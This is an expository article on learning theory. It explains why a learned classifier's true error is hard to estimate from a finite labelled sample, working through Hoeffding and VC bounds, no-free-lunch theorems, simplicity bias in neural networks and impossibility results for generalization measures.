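# Limits on estimating a learned model's true error from a finite labelled sample

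## True error, and what it means to estimate it from a sample

In supervised learning, a program fits a function to examples labelled with the correct answers, so that the function can predict answers for unlabelled examples. Engineers fit a spam filter, for instance, to messages that people have marked as spam or ordinary mail, and then run it on unmarked mail. Its users want to know how often it will be wrong on new mail. They can't measure that rate directly from the marked messages, because those messages are only a finite sample and the program chose the filter to fit them.

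Since the early 1970s, statisticians and computer scientists have proved many formulas that bound a learned function's error on new examples using its error on the training examples. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that no such formula can be accurate when the data leave many candidate functions possible, unless it comes with assumptions about the data or the learning method. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, have since treated the question as part of a wider theory of estimating the probability of an event that the data helped to select.

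### Source, sample and learner

The *data source* is a probability distribution D over input-label pairs. Much of the theory keeps to the simplest case, where the label is 0 or 1. A *sample* S is a list of n independent draws from D. A *learner*, or learning algorithm, is a rule A that turns the sample into a function A(S).

The *true error* of a function h, written L_D(h) and also called population loss or risk, is the probability that h mislabels a new draw from D. The *training error* L_S(h) is the fraction of the sample that h mislabels. The *generalization gap* is the distance between the two. True error is a property of one fitted function, unlike the average error of an algorithm over many samples.

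Suppose a source picks a whole number from 1 to 10, each with equal probability, and labels it 1 if it is 7 or more and 0 otherwise. Three draws give the sample (2, 0), (4, 0), (9, 1). A learner chooses a cut-off t and returns the function "1 if the number is at least t, and 0 otherwise". If it chooses t = 5, the function labels all three examples correctly, so its training error is 0. But the function mislabels 5 and 6, which together come up one time in five, so its true error is 0.2, and the gap between the two errors is also 0.2.

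The *hypothesis class* H is the set of functions that the learner's output, or the target, may come from. Here H contains eleven functions, one for each cut-off from 1 to 11 (the last labels everything 0). The *target function* gives the correct labels, and here it is the function with cut-off t = 7. Data are *noiseless*, or *realizable*, when some function in the class has true error zero. If the source flipped one label in twenty at random, its data would not be realizable for any class.

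A *consistent function* is a member of H that labels every example in the sample correctly. After the three draws above, the cut-offs 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 are all consistent. An *interpolating learner* returns a consistent function whenever one exists. With noiseless data, this is the same as minimising the training error, so the learner is also called an empirical risk minimiser (ERM).

The variety of labellings a class can produce matters more than the number of functions in it. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and its *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set it shatters. The cut-off functions shatter any single number, since some cut-off labels it 1 and another labels it 0. They shatter no pair, because no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. The class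 of all 1,024 labellings of the ten numbers has VC dimension 10. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual geometric example of straight lines in the plane, with one label on each side. These shatter any three points that do not lie on a line but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

### A function fixed before the data arrive

Suppose someone writes down h first and collects the sample afterwards. Score each example 1 if h mislabels it and 0 if not. The n scores are independent and each has mean L_D(h), so they behave like n tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, then gives

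P( |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for t gives t = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ). For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.043. So if h mislabels 80 of 1,000 examples, the interval for its true error is roughly 0.037 to 0.123, and intervals computed this way fail to contain the true error at most one time in twenty. Raising the confidence to 99.9% widens the margin only to about 0.062, but halving the margin at the same confidence level takes four times the data.

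The calculation does not depend on h or on the type of input. h may be a single cut-off or a neural network with a trillion parameters, and the inputs may be numbers or photographs. The same reasoning applies to held-out data, meaning labelled examples that played no part in choosing the function. The rate cannot be improved much. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proves, for a validation problem with bounded losses, that any estimator accurate to within ε with failure probability δ needs at least a constant times ε⁻²·log(1/δ) fresh examples in the worst case. The proof reduces the problem to telling apart two coins whose biases differ by about ε.

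### When the same data chose the function

The argument fails at its first step when h = A(S). The scores were independent tosses with mean L_D(h) only because h was chosen independently of the examples. When a learner searches for a function that makes few mistakes on S, the scores are low partly because of that search.

Suppose every label is a fair coin toss, unrelated to the input, so that every function has a true error of 0.5. A learner tests 1,024 functions, whose predictions are also random, on ten examples and returns the one with the fewest mistakes. Each function has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one does and the learner reports a training error of zero. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each function considered on its own, but it fails for the function the learner returns, because that function was selected using the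 same sample.

Zhao sets out the classical remedy, which requires the training error to be close to the true error for all functions in the class H at once. If H is finite, with |H| functions, summing their failure probabilities shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every gap between training and true error is at most √( (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ). With 1,000 examples, searching 1,024 functions widens the margin modestly, from 0.043 for a single function to about 0.073. For the class of all labellings of 2,000 inputs, |H| is 2 to the power 2,000 and the margin is about 0.83. This bound is uninformative, because the error rates of a perfect function and a coin toss differ by only 0.5.

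One method of estimating true error can fail where another succeeds. For example, a memorising learner might store every input it has seen with label 1 and label all other inputs 0. If the labels are noiseless, its training error is always zero, whatever its true error. But the fraction of the sample made up of inputs with label 1 that occurred exactly once is a good estimate of its true error. Feldman and colleagues trace this method to I. J. Good's 1953 work on unseen species. We should therefore ask what any estimation rule can achieve, not only what training error plus a margin can.

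### Estimators and estimability

An *estimator* is any rule that turns the sample, and perhaps the fitted function or the learning algorithm, into a number meant to be the true error. The definition sets no limit on the rule's form or on how long it takes to run. Gastpar and colleagues call a hypothesis class H *(ε, δ, n)-estimable* if there is an estimator E such that, for every learner A with outputs in H and every source D that is realizable for H,

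|E(A(S), S) − L_D(A(S))| < ε with probability at least 1 − δ over samples S of size n.

Here ε is the accuracy, δ the failure probability and n the sample size. One must choose E before knowing the source or the learner. Statisticians usually estimate a fixed property of the source, such as its mean, but the true error on the right depends on the same data used to estimate it, because a different sample would have produced a different function.

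The eleven cut-off functions are (0.056, 0.05, 1,000)-estimable, because the training error can serve as E and the finite-class margin just computed for them is slightly over 0.055. An estimator that always answers 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from the true error, for any class and with no data, so an estimator is useful only if it is much more accurate than that.

Feldman and colleagues instead measure accuracy by the mean squared error, the average of (estimate − true error)² over samples, and require it to be small for every source. A bound on either measure gives a bound on the other. If the mean squared error is α, the estimate is within ε of the true error except with probability at most α/ε², so α = 0.0001 gives accuracy 0.05 with a failure probability of at most 4%. Conversely, an estimate between 0 and 1 with accuracy ε and failure probability δ has a mean squared error of at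 most ε² + δ. When the training error is used as the estimate, its mean squared error is the mean squared generalization gap, so every classical theorem showing that this gap is small also shows that the training error is a good estimate of the true error.

### What the estimator receives

How hard the task is depends on what information E receives and which sources it must handle. In the definition above, E receives the sample and the fitted function, but no information about the learner that produced the function. We can also give E a full description of the learner, writing E(A, S) instead of E(A(S), S). If the learner is deterministic, this provides strictly more information, because A(S) can be computed from A and S. If the learner is randomised, Feldman and colleagues also give E the learner's random choices. We can also restrict the sources, so that E need only succeed on a stated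 set of them. *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies this last case, with a known algorithm and a given collection of sources.

| What goes into the estimator | What its guarantee must cover | Published formulas of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Sample and fitted function | Every learner and every source | VC dimension, size of the weights, margins, flatness of the solution |
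| Sample and learning algorithm | Every source, for that algorithm | Stability of the training procedure |
| Sample, algorithm and a restricted set of sources | The sources in the set, for that algorithm | Measures of how much information the fitted function holds about the sample |

The placing of published formulas follows Gastpar and colleagues, who say themselves that others might sort them differently.

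Knowing which algorithm produced a function can determine whether its training error is a reliable estimate of its true error. Suppose a learner ignores its data and always returns the same function h₀. If the estimator's designer knows this, the training error of h₀ is an excellent estimate, because h₀ was fixed in advance and Hoeffding's inequality applies. If h₀ makes no mistakes on 20 examples, that is strong evidence that its true error is low, since a fixed function with true error 0.3 would make no mistakes with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. Now suppose the designer receives the same h₀ and the same 20 examples without knowing the learner. An interpolating learner would have returned a function with no mistakes on the sample whatever its true error, so the absence of mistakes may not be evidence of low true error.

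Knowing about the source helps in a different way. In the example with whole numbers, the sample left the targets 5 to 9 open, and the learner returned 5, so its true error could be 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. If we know from elsewhere that the target is 7 or 8, the error is 0.2 or 0.3, and an estimate of 0.25 is within 0.05 of the truth. This improvement comes entirely from the assumption about the target, and the 0.05 bound holds only if that assumption is true.

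### Every source, or sources on average

A guarantee for every source must hold for the least favourable one. A weaker guarantee requires only that the estimate be good with high probability when a source is picked uniformly at random from a finite family and the sample is then drawn from it, with the probability taken over both random steps. Gastpar and colleagues call an algorithm and a family *estimable on average* when some estimator meets this requirement. An estimator that always fails on one source out of a hundred and never on the others has an average failure probability of 1% and a worst-case failure probability of 100%.

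A guarantee is more valuable when it holds in the worst case, but an impossibility result is more valuable when it holds on average. If every estimator fails with probability η on average over a family of sources, then for each estimator some source in the family causes failure with probability at least η, which also rules out a worst-case guarantee. In addition, at least a share η/2 of the sources must each cause failure with probability at least η/2. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single unusual distribution, though whether the family resembles real data remains an open question. Restricting the family to noiseless sources also strengthens an impossibility result, because an estimator that can't handle noiseless sources can't handle any larger class that includes them.

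### Tight bounds and good estimators

Most papers give upper bounds on the true error rather than estimates of it. A bound b(S) is *valid* if it is rarely below the true error, and *tight* if it is also close to it. Gastpar and colleagues show that good estimators and tight bounds are nearly equivalent. Given an estimator E with accuracy ε and failure probability δ, let b = E + ε. Whenever the estimate is within ε of the true error, the true error lies between b − 2ε and b, so b is valid and at most 2ε too high. For example, if ε is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.12, then b is 0.17 and the true error lies between 0.07 and 0.17. Conversely, a valid bound that is at most ε too high is an estimator with accuracy ε. A proof that no good estimator exists therefore also rules out tight bounds, up to a factor of two in ε.

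A bound can be valid without being tight. The bound "at most 1" is valid for every function and every source, but it is useless. Learning theorists call a bound *vacuous* when it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. Many bounds fall between vacuous and tight, and a bound can do so even if its proof is sound. If a learner does well on one source and badly on another, and the two tend to produce samples and fitted functions that look alike, a formula that must be valid for both has to return a large number for both. That number is correct for the bad case but far too pessimistic for the good one. Gastpar and colleagues suggest this partly explains the results of a 2020 survey, in which Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than a dozen published bounds on neural networks and found none that was tight throughout.

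### The overparameterized setting

The limits apply when there are too few data to determine the target. The number of parameters is an unreliable guide to this condition, although people usually describe it as a network having many more parameters than training examples. Zhao points to the functions that label a real number x by the sign of sin(ax). They have a single parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labelling of suitably chosen points. Gastpar and colleagues note the opposite case, in which a network of many layers with no nonlinear step between them has far more parameters than a one-layer network but computes the same functions.

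A sounder criterion is a VC dimension well above n. Large networks with far more parameters than examples commonly meet it, since under mild conditions the VC dimension of a network with at least three layers grows at least in proportion to its number of connections. But this criterion is also rigid, because it requires the class to produce every labelling of some large set, even though a class that could produce nearly all of them would make learning almost as hard.

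Gastpar and colleagues therefore define overparameterization by its effect on learners. A hypothesis class H, a finite family of sources realizable for H, and a sample size n form an *(α, β, n)-overparameterized setting* if no learner, randomised or not, achieves a true error below α with probability at least 1 − β when the source is drawn uniformly from the family and the sample is drawn from that source. This means no learner does well on average over those sources. A VC dimension well above n implies the condition, because when every labelling of a shattered set is a possible target, the labels of inputs outside the sample are random and no learner can predict them. So an impossibility proved under the new definition also holds under the older one.

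Under this definition, whether a network is overparameterized depends on the sources as well as the network. Suppose a learner can choose among all 1,024 ways of labelling the numbers 1 to 10 with 0 or 1. If every labelling is a possible target, the example (4, 0) gives the label of 4 only. If the only possible targets are the eleven cut-offs, the same example also determines the labels of 1, 2 and 3. A large network trained on photographs may be in either situation, depending on what one assumes about photographs, and Gastpar and colleagues concede that a critic could deny that their condition holds in the cases of practical interest.

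True error is hard to estimate when the learner might have done well or badly and the sample is not enough to tell which. It can be easy to estimate even when learning fails. Suppose any labelling of a million inputs could be the target, and a learner memorises 1,000 examples and labels everything else 0. For all but a minute share of the targets, its true error is very close to 0.5, so always estimating 0.5 is accurate. Feldman and colleagues make the general point that when a learner is sure to do badly, its error is high but known. Conversely, a family of sources can have an accurate learner and still admit no tight bound that would verify success for every algorithm, as Gastpar and colleagues stress in their 2025 paper.

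In that situation the limits are *information-theoretic*, meaning that the data do not contain the answer, so a faster computer does not help. An encrypted message is different, because the ciphertext may fully determine it and recovering it may merely take too long. In the earlier example, the sample was (2, 0), (4, 0), (9, 1) and the learner chose t = 5. If all eleven cut-offs were equally likely targets beforehand, the five consistent with the sample are equally likely afterwards, since each would have produced it with the same probability. These updated probabilities are called the *posterior*. Under the posterior, the possible true errors 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have mean 0.2 and variance 0.02. The best possible estimate is therefore 0.2, with a mean squared error of 0.02, and even a computer of unlimited speed that listed every consistent function could not improve on it.

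## Why all functions that fit the sample stay equally likely

In the example with eleven cut-offs, every target that fitted the sample remained equally likely. The same holds when any labelling of the inputs could be the target, but then the sample gives no information about the labels of the inputs it leaves out.

### Deriving the posterior

Suppose the hypothesis class shatters d inputs, and a source draws each of them with probability 1/d. We choose the target f uniformly at random from the 2^d labellings of these inputs, so each labelling has a prior probability of 2^(−d). The source always labels an input x as f(x). The learner receives a sample S of n draws containing m distinct inputs, where m is smaller than n if any input repeats.

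A labelling that disagrees with any label in S could not have produced S. If f agrees with all of them, the probability of S is just the probability of drawing those n inputs in that order:

P(S | f) = (1/d)^n.

The right-hand side is the same for every consistent f. The sample fixes m labels and leaves the other d − m free, so there are 2^(d−m) consistent labellings, and Bayes' rule gives each of them the posterior probability

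P(f | S) = 2^(−d)·d^(−n) / [ 2^(d−m) · 2^(−d)·d^(−n) ] = 1 / 2^(d−m).

Put differently, the label of each unseen input is still an independent fair coin toss, exactly as it was before anyone collected the sample.

Suppose there are four inputs, numbered 1 to 4, and the sample is (1, 0), (2, 0). Four of the sixteen possible labellings fit this sample. They label inputs 3 and 4 as 0,0 or 0,1 or 1,0 or 1,1, and each has probability 1/4. A learner that predicts 0 for inputs 3 and 4 makes no mistakes under the first labelling, one under the second or third, and two under the fourth. Its true error is therefore 0 with probability 1/4, 1/4 with probability 1/2, and 1/2 with probability 1/4. Any other pair of predictions gives the same three probabilities, since it only changes which labelling leads to which number of mistakes. The probabilities are also the same if the learner chooses its predictions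 at random.

For general d and m, an interpolating learner makes no mistakes on the m inputs it has seen and is wrong on each of the others with probability 1/2. Its true error is the number of heads in d − m fair coin tosses, divided by d. The mean is (d − m)/2d and the standard deviation is √(d − m)/2d. Gastpar and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to these tosses, which gives

P( true error < (d − m)/2d − t ) ≤ exp( −2t²d² / (d − m) ).

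If the learner has seen 5,000 of 10,000 inputs, its true error has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.0035. The chance of a true error below 0.23 is at most e^(−16), or about one in nine million. If the learner instead receives 5,000 random draws that can repeat, it sees only about 3,935 different inputs on average, and its mean error rises to about 0.30.

As in the earlier case of a million arbitrarily labelled inputs, the error is high but predictable, because (d − m)/2d is an accurate estimate under the uniform prior. To obtain a limit on estimators, Gastpar and colleagues then exchange the fitted function and the target, a step that relies on the posterior derived above.

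### What each premise contributes

The derivation assumes that the inputs have the same distribution whatever the target is, that the labels contain no noise, and that all targets have the same prior probability. To see what each assumption does, write π(f) for the prior probability of f and P_f(S) for the probability that the source with target f produces S. The general posterior is

P(f | S) = π(f)·P_f(S) / Σ_g π(g)·P_g(S),

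where the sum runs over all possible targets g. Gastpar and colleagues use a version of this formula for a uniform choice among sources instead of targets. If several sources share a target function, that function's weight is the sum of theirs.

Dividing the formula for f by the formula for g gives the odds between two targets:

P(f | S) / P(g | S) = [ π(f) / π(g) ] · [ P_f(S) / P_g(S) ].

When the labels are noiseless and the input distribution is shared, the last factor is 1 for any two consistent targets, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. This holds for any prior. The posterior is uniform over the consistent targets only when they were equally likely under the prior.

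The targets must share an input distribution, but it need not be uniform. When some inputs are more common than others, the consistent targets remain equally likely and the unseen labels remain coin tosses, though a mistake on a common input adds more to the true error. The calculation also doesn't depend on what the inputs are. Gastpar and colleagues give the example of a standard set of natural images, drawn uniformly, with a sample half the size of the set. Using natural images doesn't help if nothing connects them to their labels.

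The posterior changes if the target affects which inputs are drawn. Suppose that in the four-input example the source draws an input labelled 1 twice as often as an input labelled 0. If a target gives k of the four inputs the label 1, each input labelled 0 is drawn with probability 1/(4 + k), so the sample (1, 0), (2, 0) has probability 1/(4 + k)². This is 1/16 if inputs 3 and 4 both have label 0, but only 1/36 if both have label 1. The chance that input 3 has label 1 falls from 0.5 to about 0.40, because its absence from the sample is less likely if it has that label.

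Unequal priors have a more direct effect. Suppose the prior probability of a labelling falls by a factor of four each time the label changes between neighbouring inputs. The labelling 0,0,0,0 has no changes, 0,0,0,1 and 0,0,1,1 have one each, and 0,0,1,0 has two. After the sample, their probabilities are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 4 : 1.

| Labels of inputs 3 and 4 | All premises hold | Inputs labelled 1 come up twice as often | Prior favours few changes of label |
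|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.367 | 0.64 |
| 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.16 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.04 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.163 | 0.16 |

Under the prior in the last column, a learner that predicts 0 for inputs 3 and 4 has a mean true error of 0.13, compared with 0.25 under the uniform prior. If each change of label instead multiplies the prior by four, the same learner's mean error is 0.28. A preference for smooth labellings therefore lowers the error if the targets tend to be smooth but raises it if they tend to be jagged, and the sample (1, 0), (2, 0) fits both kinds of target.

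Label noise works differently. Suppose the source flips each label in the sample with probability ρ, where ρ is below 1/2. A target that disagrees with k of the n examples then has likelihood

P(S | f) = (1/d)^n · ρ^k · (1 − ρ)^(n−k),

so no target is ruled out, and each disagreement multiplies a target's weight by ρ/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.1 and the same two examples, all sixteen labellings survive. The four that agree with both examples have a posterior probability of 0.2025 each, the eight that disagree with one have 0.0225, and the four that disagree with both have 0.0025. Repeated draws of an input now carry information: if it comes up three times with labels 1, 1 and 0, the odds are nine to one that its target label is 1. But two targets that differ only on inputs 3 and 4 disagree with the same number of examples and so have equal weight. Noise makes the learner less sure of the inputs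 it has seen and tells it nothing about the others.

The coin tosses also depend on every labelling being a possible target. A uniform prior over a smaller class still leaves the consistent functions equally likely, but their labels on unseen inputs can favour 0 or 1, or depend on each other. For example, of the five cut-offs that fit the sample (2, 0), (4, 0), (9, 1), all give the number 10 the label 1, four give it to 8, and only one gives it to 5.

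### No-free-lunch theorems

These calculations belong to a family of results known as no-free-lunch theorems, most of them from the 1990s. David Wolpert had already proved the central point in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, a paper on neural networks and other methods of fitting functions. He showed that reasoning alone cannot justify a link between reproducing a training set and being right outside it, so anyone who relies on such a link is assuming something about the physical universe.

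Schaffer (1994) stated in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* that a learner that does better than chance in some learning situations must do worse than chance by an equal total amount in others. In the four-input example, a learner that predicts 0 for inputs 3 and 4 has an accuracy on them of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0 under the four remaining targets. Subtracting the chance accuracy of 1/2 gives +1/2, 0, 0 and −1/2, which sum to zero. The differences also sum to zero for every other pair of predictions.

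The best-known version concerns *off-training-set error*, the error rate on inputs that do not appear in the sample. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two algorithms, loosely speaking, the first has the lower expected off-training-set error on as many targets as the second does. This applies even to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms by repeatedly setting aside part of the sample and testing them on it. Averaged over all targets, cross-validation does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the algorithm that did worst in those tests. This is because the part set aside still belongs to the sample, and under a uniform prior the labels in the sample are independent of the labels outside it.

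The theorem holds for loss functions such as the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes. Under squared error, some predictions are better than others even when the labels are coin tosses. Predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 every time, while predicting 0 or 1 gives an average loss of 0.5.

Wolpert also showed that one can't infer a low off-training-set error from a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set. This seems to contradict the VC theory described earlier, partly because he measured off-training-set error instead of true error. If a sample covers 990 of 1,000 equally likely inputs, an interpolating learner has a mean true error of 0.005 under the uniform prior but a mean off-training-set error of 0.5.

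Suppose someone fixes a single function h in advance, the target is uniformly random over the labellings of 1,000 inputs, and the sample covers 500 of them. The chance that h fits all 500 is 2^(−500). Conditional on that fit, its error on the other 500 inputs still averages 0.5, as Wolpert's theorem requires. This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which only bounds the probability that a low training error and a high true error occur together. Under this prior they rarely do, because h almost never fits the sample.

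In a 1994 paper on the sample complexity of Bayesian learning, David Haussler, Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire studied how error falls with sample size when the target function is drawn from a prior that the learner knows and that need not be uniform. One of their learners, the Gibbs algorithm, picks a function at random from the posterior, and its expected error is at most twice that of the best possible predictor. If an unseen input has label 0 with posterior probability 0.8, the best predictor answers 0 and is wrong 20% of the time, while the Gibbs algorithm is wrong 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. When the prior is uniform over all labellings, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, both are wrong half the time on unseen inputs, so knowing the prior doesn't help.

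*A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (AIhub, 2021) describes a more recent result that quantifies the trade-off for kernel regression, a method whose predictions can be broken down into a fixed set of patterns called eigenfunctions. Each pattern is given a score for how well the method learns it. The scores always add up to the number of training examples, so a kernel that learns some patterns better must learn others worse.

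### The objection that real targets are simple

*For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a response to Schaffer, concedes that the conservation law is true but argues that it matters only in a "uniformly random universe", because it adds up performance over all targets without regard to how probable each one is. The paper proposes weighting each target by its probability instead.

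The uniform prior is an extreme assumption, as a small example shows. Suppose there are 128 inputs, and someone gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that every label is 0, and otherwise regards the target as uniformly random. They then see 64 different inputs, all labelled 0. A uniformly random target would produce those labels with probability 2^(−64), so the odds in favour of the constant target are now about eighteen trillion to one. Someone who started with a uniform prior would still regard the remaining 64 labels as fair coin tosses.

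The objection is stronger for neural networks, because researchers have measured which functions they tend to produce. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis began this work in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). They studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. When they set the network's parameters at random, the functions that came up most often all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, meaning a compression program could considerably shorten each function's list of 128 outputs.

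That experiment could not show whether the bias towards simplicity made networks generalize, because the researchers had no way to vary the bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it by changing the size of the random initial weights in networks with tanh activation functions, where larger weights weaken the bias. They trained networks with small and large initial weights on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no training mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. For comparison, they also tested an "unbiased learner" that picks uniformly among the 2^64 functions consistent with the sample. It did no better than chance on any target, as the coin-toss calculation predicts. Networks with small initial weights did far better on simple targets than networks with large ones, but both did badly on very complex targets.

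The strength of the bias toward simple functions matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the networks with small weights, the probability of each such function falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the two effects cancel and the network is about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. In the networks with the largest weights, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this did not offset the growth in numbers, and the networks mostly produced complex functions.

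Mingard and colleagues also tested whether Bayes' rule describes what training does. A function with error ε over all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. They multiplied this by the probability that an untrained network produces a function of a given complexity, and the result closely matched the complexities of the functions that trained networks learned. They couldn't repeat the full calculation for images, but larger initial weights also raised the error on handwritten digits and small photographs.

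The uniform prior is a limiting case of these networks. An infinitely wide tanh network produces every function with equal probability as its depth and the size of its weights grow without limit. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) derived this result in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the same study. Engineers do not normally use such networks, which would learn nothing about unseen inputs.

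These results are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Mingard and colleagues note that even the best of these networks has an error of 0.5 on unseen inputs when averaged over all 2^128 targets. Under an ideal measure of complexity, half of all functions have the maximum complexity, so a slight deficit on each of them offsets a large advantage on the few simple ones. Mingard and colleagues found that their network could do worse than chance on one such function, parity, which gives the label 1 to inputs containing an odd number of 1s.

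### What the uniform prior is for

Despite this objection, the theorems hold whether or not anyone believes in the uniform prior. They use it only to calculate an average, which proves that hard sources exist. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, gives the argument for any learner and a class that shatters 2n inputs, where n is the sample size.

The sample misses at least half of the 2n inputs, so a new draw is unseen with probability at least 1/2. If the target is uniformly random, the learner mislabels an unseen input with probability 1/2, so its expected error, averaged over targets, is at least 1/4. At least one target must have an expected error no smaller than this average, and therefore at least 1/4. For that target, Markov's inequality applied to the learner's accuracy shows that the true error is 1/8 or less with probability at most (1 − 1/4)/(1 − 1/8) = 6/7. The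 true error is therefore above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The conclusion concerns one fixed, noiseless source and involves no prior. The target is chosen at random only in the proof, a technique called the probabilistic method. Sutherland applies it to larger samples by giving one input most of the probability, so that the sample probably still misses at least half of the others. For a class of VC dimension d, every learner then has some source on which its true error exceeds (d − 1)/(32n) with probability above 1%. With d = 1,001 and n = 10,000, that is an error of about 0.003.

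The hard source depends on the learner and on the sample size, and another learner may do perfectly well on it. Sutherland warns against reading more into the theorem, because "the world is not uniformly random" and experience shows that some classes work better than others. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every source, but it allows one restricted to simple targets, provided someone states the restriction and has reason to believe it.

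The experiments on simplicity bias do not by themselves give a reason to reject the uniform prior over targets. They measure how often a network with random weights produces each function, whereas the posterior over targets depends on how often each target occurs in the world. A network can prefer simple functions just as strongly when the target is complex. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that common image collections are simple, including a study which found that images of handwritten digits vary in about 15 effective dimensions, although each has 784 pixels. But this evidence is about the images alone, while the uniform prior is a claim about how labels relate to images. Better evidence against it is that networks classify new images well, as tests on held-out data show.

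Knowledge about the target function can be useful without concerning its simplicity. Mingard and colleagues consider functions that assign the label 1 to exactly 32 of the 128 inputs. Most of these functions are complex, but a learner that always answers 0 has a true error of exactly 0.25 on every one of them. Anyone who knows the proportion of inputs labelled 1 can work this out without seeing any examples.

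Learning theory also doesn't define which functions count as simple. Sutherland points out that reversing the label every function in a class gives to some chosen inputs leaves the class's VC dimension unchanged, however contrived the functions now look. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter tried to fill this gap in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). They argued for a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They showed that some algorithms then do well on all structured problems, though a computer can only approach these algorithms in the limit. Kolmogorov complexity still depends on the choice of programming language, and Mingard and colleagues observe that a suitable choice can make any given string as simple as one likes.

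## Estimating from the fitted function and the sample alone

When any labelling of d inputs could be the target, nearly every function consistent with the sample has a true error close to (d − m)/2d, where m is the number of different inputs in the sample. A learner can do much better if its inductive bias happens to favour the target. Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2024 that no formula can reliably detect this from the fitted function and the sample alone.

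### A learner that defeats a given bound

Published bounds often take the form

L_D(A(S)) < L_S(A(S)) + C(A(S), S),

where C is some measure of complexity that depends on the fitted function and the sample. Before their main theorems, Gastpar and colleagues give a short argument that any such bound is loose for some learner and source. Suppose the data are noiseless and the bound never fails. Define a learner A_C that searches all the consistent functions and returns the one with the smallest value of C. Its training error is zero, so C alone bounds its true error. The target f is also consistent, so C can't be smaller for f than for the function that A_C returned:

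L_D(A_C(S)) < C(A_C(S), S) ≤ C(f, S).

In an overparameterized setting, no learner does well on average over the sources, so on some source, A_C has a true error above α with probability at least β. Whenever that happens, C(f, S) is above α too. A learner that always returns f has zero true error on the same source, but in those cases the bound on its error is above α.

In the four-input example, the sample is (1, 0), (2, 0), and four labellings of inputs 3 and 4 remain possible. Suppose C is 0.1 for the labelling 0,0, 0.3 for 0,1 and for 1,0, and 0.6 for 1,1. The learner returns 0,0. If the target is 1,1, the true error is 0.5 and the bound of 0.1 is false, so the designer of C must raise its value for 0,0 to at least 0.5. The learner then returns 0,1, and if the target is 1,0, the designer must make the same correction. Eventually C is at least 0.5 for all four labellings, including the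 target, whose true error is 0.

Bounds used in practice may fail with some small probability δ, but this changes the result little. On the bad source, A_C's true error exceeds α with probability at least β, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Both happen together with probability at least β − δ, and C(f, S) then exceeds α.

This argument gives one bad combination of learner and source for each bound, and it applies only to upper bounds. The paper's next two theorems apply to every estimator and show failures across many combinations.

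### Exchanging the target and the fitted function

Suppose again that a class shatters d equally likely inputs, that the target f is uniformly random among their 2^d labellings, and that the sample S contains n draws. The *matched learner* has a default function, chosen without using the data, and returns it whenever it fits S. This default happens to be f. The *random learner* returns a function h chosen uniformly at random from those consistent with S. An estimator receives the pair (S, f) if the learner is matched and (S, h) if it is random.

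These two pairs have the same distribution. For the matched learner, the chance of choosing a particular f and then drawing a particular sample consistent with it is

P(S, f) = 2^(−d) · d^(−n).

For the random learner, the sample comes first. Any of 2^(d−m) targets could have produced S, so P(S) = 2^(d−m) · 2^(−d) · d^(−n). The learner then returns a particular consistent h with probability 1/2^(d−m), which gives

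P(S, h) = 2^(d−m) · 2^(−d) · d^(−n) · 1/2^(d−m) = 2^(−d) · d^(−n).

A function that disagrees with the sample has probability zero in both cases. For example, with four inputs and the sample (1, 0), (2, 0), each of the four possible pairs has probability 1/256 under either learner.

Any estimator's output therefore has the same distribution under the two learners, but their true errors are very different. The matched learner's function is the target, so its true error is 0. The random learner is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its true error is about (d − m)/2d.

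If d = 1,000 and the sample has 500 different inputs, the random learner's true error has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.011. An estimate within 1/8 of the truth must be below 0.125 for the matched learner and above roughly 0.125 for the random one. An estimator that gives an answer below 0.125 with probability p is therefore right with probability at most p for the matched learner and at most about 1 − p for the random one. These two bounds add up to about 1, so the estimator's probability of being right is at most about 1/2 for at least one of the learners.

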